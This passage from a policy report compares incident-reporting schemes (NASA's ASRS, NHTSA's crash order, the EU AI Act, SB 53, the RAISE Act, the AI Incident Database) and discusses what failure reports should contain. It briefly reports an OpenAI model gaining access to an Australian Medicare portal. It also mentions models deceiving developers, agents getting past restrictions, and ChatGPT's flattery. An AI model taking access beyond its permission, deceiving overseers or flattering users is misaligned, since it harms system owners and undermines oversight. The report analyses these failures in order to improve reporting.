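$$|\text{error}|\le\rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu.$$

Here $C_Y$ measures how much the missing variables would help to predict the model's mistakes, and $C_D$ measures how much they would help to explain the difference between the settings. The factor $\rho$ measures how closely those two effects are related, while $\sigma$ and $\nu$ come from the data. If $C_Y$ or $C_D$ is zero, the error is zero, so a missing variable matters only if it affects the model's performance and differs between the settings. In the Thai clinics, room lighting did both, and correcting for patients' age or disease severity would not have accounted for it.

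Nobody can calculate $C_Y$, $C_D$ and $\rho$ without the missing variables. The researchers suggest choosing plausible values by comparison with variables they observed, which is reasonable but could fail if the missing one is unusually important. With labelled cases from the new setting, they can work backwards from the model's actual performance to see how strong the missing variables would have to be to explain it. So a modest test in the new setting is again more useful than a further correction to old data. The test still covers only the conditions at the time, so a clinic that tests its camera in a newly darkened room will learn little about photographs taken after someone removes the blinds.

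## Reporting failures so that others can use them

The second shuttle company could check its own vehicles for the stop-sign fault only because it knew what had gone wrong in the first company's. A headline about a shuttle driving past a road worker would not have been enough. People working in another setting need six kinds of information to learn from a failure. The public record of Waymo's school bus fault is unusually detailed, but even it lacks some of them.

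| What a reader needs | What it is for | Waymo's school bus fault |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Finding out whether they have the same software | Release of 20 August 2025 |
| Operating conditions | Judging whether the fault could occur in their setting | A stopped bus with its signals on |
| Exposure | Turning a count into a rate | NHTSA asked for it, but it is not public |
| Mechanism | Knowing what to test | New predictions combined with an older feature, for 12 citations |
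| Earlier test results | Knowing which tests miss the fault | Not described in the recall report |
| Result of the repair | Deciding whether to copy it | Disputed |

A failure report is more useful if it includes the system's earlier test results, which are easy to overlook. If a fault got through a particular test, other developers learn that passing the same test is weak evidence that their own systems don't have it.

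### How aviation collects reports

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, but there was no way to share the information with other airlines (NASA, 2021).

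The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. It received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union said the reports could not go to the FAA and suggested NASA, which does aviation research but has no power over pilots' licences. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. NASA runs it and the FAA funds it.

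Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report their own mistakes, or hazards they have noticed, to NASA. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter for more detail. NASA removes everything that identifies the reporter, sends back the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroys the original report. It adds selected reports to a public database and can alert whoever has the authority to correct a reported hazard.

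In return, the FAA waives fines and licence suspensions, although it can still find that a violation occurred. The waiver applies only if the violation was unintentional and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The reporter must also have had no violations in the previous five years and must file within 10 days. A federal regulation quoted by NASA (2016) also bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except those about accidents or crimes.

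By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X that was hard to see in bad weather and move it closer to the runway edge. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern and arranged to correct them.

These examples show that reports can change practice, but NASA chose them as successes and does not give the share of alerts that led to a change. They also can't show how many accidents the system has prevented. There is better evidence that its protections encourage people to report. The FAA's own programme had received no reports, while NASA's averaged about 400 a month in its early days. But NASA's scheme combined a new recipient with incentives to report, so we can't tell from this comparison which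 mattered more.

### Crash reports without mileage

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report crashes involving driverless systems, or driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed under a person's supervision. NHTSA can fine companies that don't report. The requirement applies only if the system was on at some point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. Companies have five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag opened, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For driverless systems, they also have five days to report a crash that required a tow truck, and must report most lesser crashes by the middle of the following month.

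The order defines a crash as a physical impact, so the data would not include a Waymo car passing a school bus without a collision, even if many children were nearby.

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but companies can ask it to withhold three fields. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, these are the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Other companies need these details to check for the same fault. Basic facts such as the type of road remain public.

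The order doesn't require companies to report mileage or fleet size. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to add mileage, near misses or independent verification, partly because doing so would increase the burden on companies. The agency considers the order an early warning and can request mileage when it investigates.

The extra work is a weak reason not to collect mileage. NHTSA estimates that companies spend 19,208 hours a year on these reports. If each of the 67 companies it expects to report driverless crashes spent two hours a month on a mileage figure, that would add 1,608 hours a year, or about 8%. Reporting near misses would take much more work, because companies would first have to define and detect them.

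NHTSA has a stronger reason to reject verification: it wants reports while the evidence is fresh. So the first reports can be incomplete, and companies don't have to search for the missing facts. The agency expects updates to only 4% of the five-day reports on driverless vehicles, so many entries probably never explain the cause. Repairs are in a separate recall database.

### European and state laws

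Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The company must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. This rule is useful because a software update that fixes a fault can also remove the evidence of what caused it.

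The company must report the incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone died, and within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. It can send an incomplete report first. If it built the system on its own general-purpose model, it generally reports to the European Commission's AI Office instead. Article 73 does not require anyone to publish the reports.

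Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism from industry that many of these terms are vague. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only the breaches of rights, and other failures fall under the rules for medical devices. Someone looking for failures of medical AI would therefore have to search more than one reporting system.

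The European Commission originally expected the reporting duty in Article 73 of the AI Act to apply from August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The change does not mention Article 73's starting date, and Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* still gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act generally applies. But the duty probably has little practical effect before the later dates, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify them do not yet apply. Most systems on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

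California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of AI models trained with very large amounts of computing power. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

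Both state laws target catastrophes. In California, an incident qualifies if, for example, a developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that greatly increases a catastrophic risk. ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 would almost certainly not have qualified.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit organisation, has a much broader scope and can include failures that no law covers. Anyone can submit an incident, usually with a link to a news story, and editors group the stories about each event. The entries can only be as detailed as those stories.

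| Scheme | Who reports what | To whom, and how fast | What the public sees | Usually missing for outside readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Aviation workers, mistakes and hazards | NASA, within 10 days for immunity | Selected reports without names | Exposure, result of the repair |
| NHTSA's order | 106 named companies, crashes | NHTSA, five days or monthly | Monthly data, with up to three fields withheld | Exposure, earlier tests, result of the repair |
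| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems, serious incidents | National authorities or the AI Office, 2 to 15 days | No duty to publish reports | All six |
| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, critical incidents | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days or less | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | All six |
| RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models, critical incidents | Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | Annual report by the state | Probably all six |
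| AI Incident Database | Anyone, harm or near-harm from AI | The database's editors, no deadline | All accepted entries | Exposure, and often everything except the conditions |

### Three months to a warning

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's models gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August, more than a month later, and told the Australian government in September, more than two months after the model gained access.

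Until someone told them about the intrusion, the people responsible for the portal had little reason to look for it, close the route, or check whether anyone else had used that route. If they had kept access logs for only 60 days, the record of the entry would have been deleted before the warning arrived.

A strict reporting deadline would have shortened only the second part of the delay, because deadlines start when a company learns of an incident. To shorten the first part, OpenAI would have needed to monitor its models more closely or review its test records sooner.

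The new AI laws might not have required a report. SB 53 focuses on injury and catastrophic risk, and the EU reporting duty covers high-risk systems on the European market. Neither requires a developer to warn the organisation whose system its model entered. That organisation can do the most with an early warning, so the developer should warn it even before understanding the cause.

### Why counts of reports are not failure rates

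Reports to NASA fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020. Far fewer planes were flying in the first year of the pandemic, so the drop does not show that pilots had become more careful.

Better record-keeping can also make a company look worse. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed crash data may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to tell it. A regulator that ranked companies by these counts would discourage them from recording crashes.

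Another problem with news-based databases is that journalists decide what gets in. Suppose a robotaxi fails 100 times and the press covers half of them, while a hospital alarm fails 10,000 times and the press covers one in a thousand. The database then has 50 entries for the taxi and 10 for the alarm, although the alarm failed a hundred times as often. A car blocking a street is easy to film, but a death after a late alarm may look like an ordinary death from sepsis. Coverage also varies with the country, the language and the company's fame.

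Comparing two databases does not solve this. If one lists $a$ incidents, the other lists $b$, and $m$ appear in both, the total number is about

$$\frac{ab}{m},$$

provided that the lists are independent. Lists of 100 and 80 incidents with 40 in common suggest a total of 200. But if both lists come from the news, a famous incident is likely to be in both and an unreported one in neither. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low. Even the correct total would not give a failure rate without the number of trips or patients.

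These databases are much better for discovering that a kind of failure is possible. One well-documented case can be enough to justify a test.

### What to publish and what to withhold

The main argument for publishing failures widely is that a company that finds a fault can't know who else has it. United's crew could not have known that a TWA crew would make the same mistake. Anthropic's search of its own records after the Hugging Face disclosure is only one example, but it shows how quickly a competitor with good records can use a report.

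A detailed report of how an agent got past a restriction could help attackers exploit systems that still have the same weakness. This is a good reason to warn the operators of those systems privately and delay publishing the technical details until they have had time to fix the weakness, but it doesn't justify hiding for months that the failure happened or which version was involved.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets. NHTSA tells them to keep confidentiality requests narrow and can reject those requests, but it lets them ask to keep the software version name secret. The name reveals very little about how the software works, and another operator may need it to check whether its own system has the same fault. It would be better to publish the version and withhold only the parts of the written account that reveal the design.

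Fear of punishment is the most serious objection to reporting failures, since it may be why the FAA's first programme received no reports. Aviation's solution was to remove names from reports, but AI companies could not adopt this as easily. NASA can remove a pilot's name and still tell an airport which painted X is hard to see. If a report left out the names of an AI developer and its model, other companies could not tell whether they used the same component. Readers could also often guess the developer, because there are so few large ones.

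A sensible compromise would protect the employee who makes the report but name the system. As in aviation, immunity should cover honest mistakes that people report promptly, but not accidents or deliberate violations. An independent body could receive the reports, so that an engineer who sees agents accessing the internet when they shouldn't can report it there if the warning doesn't reach the right people inside the company.
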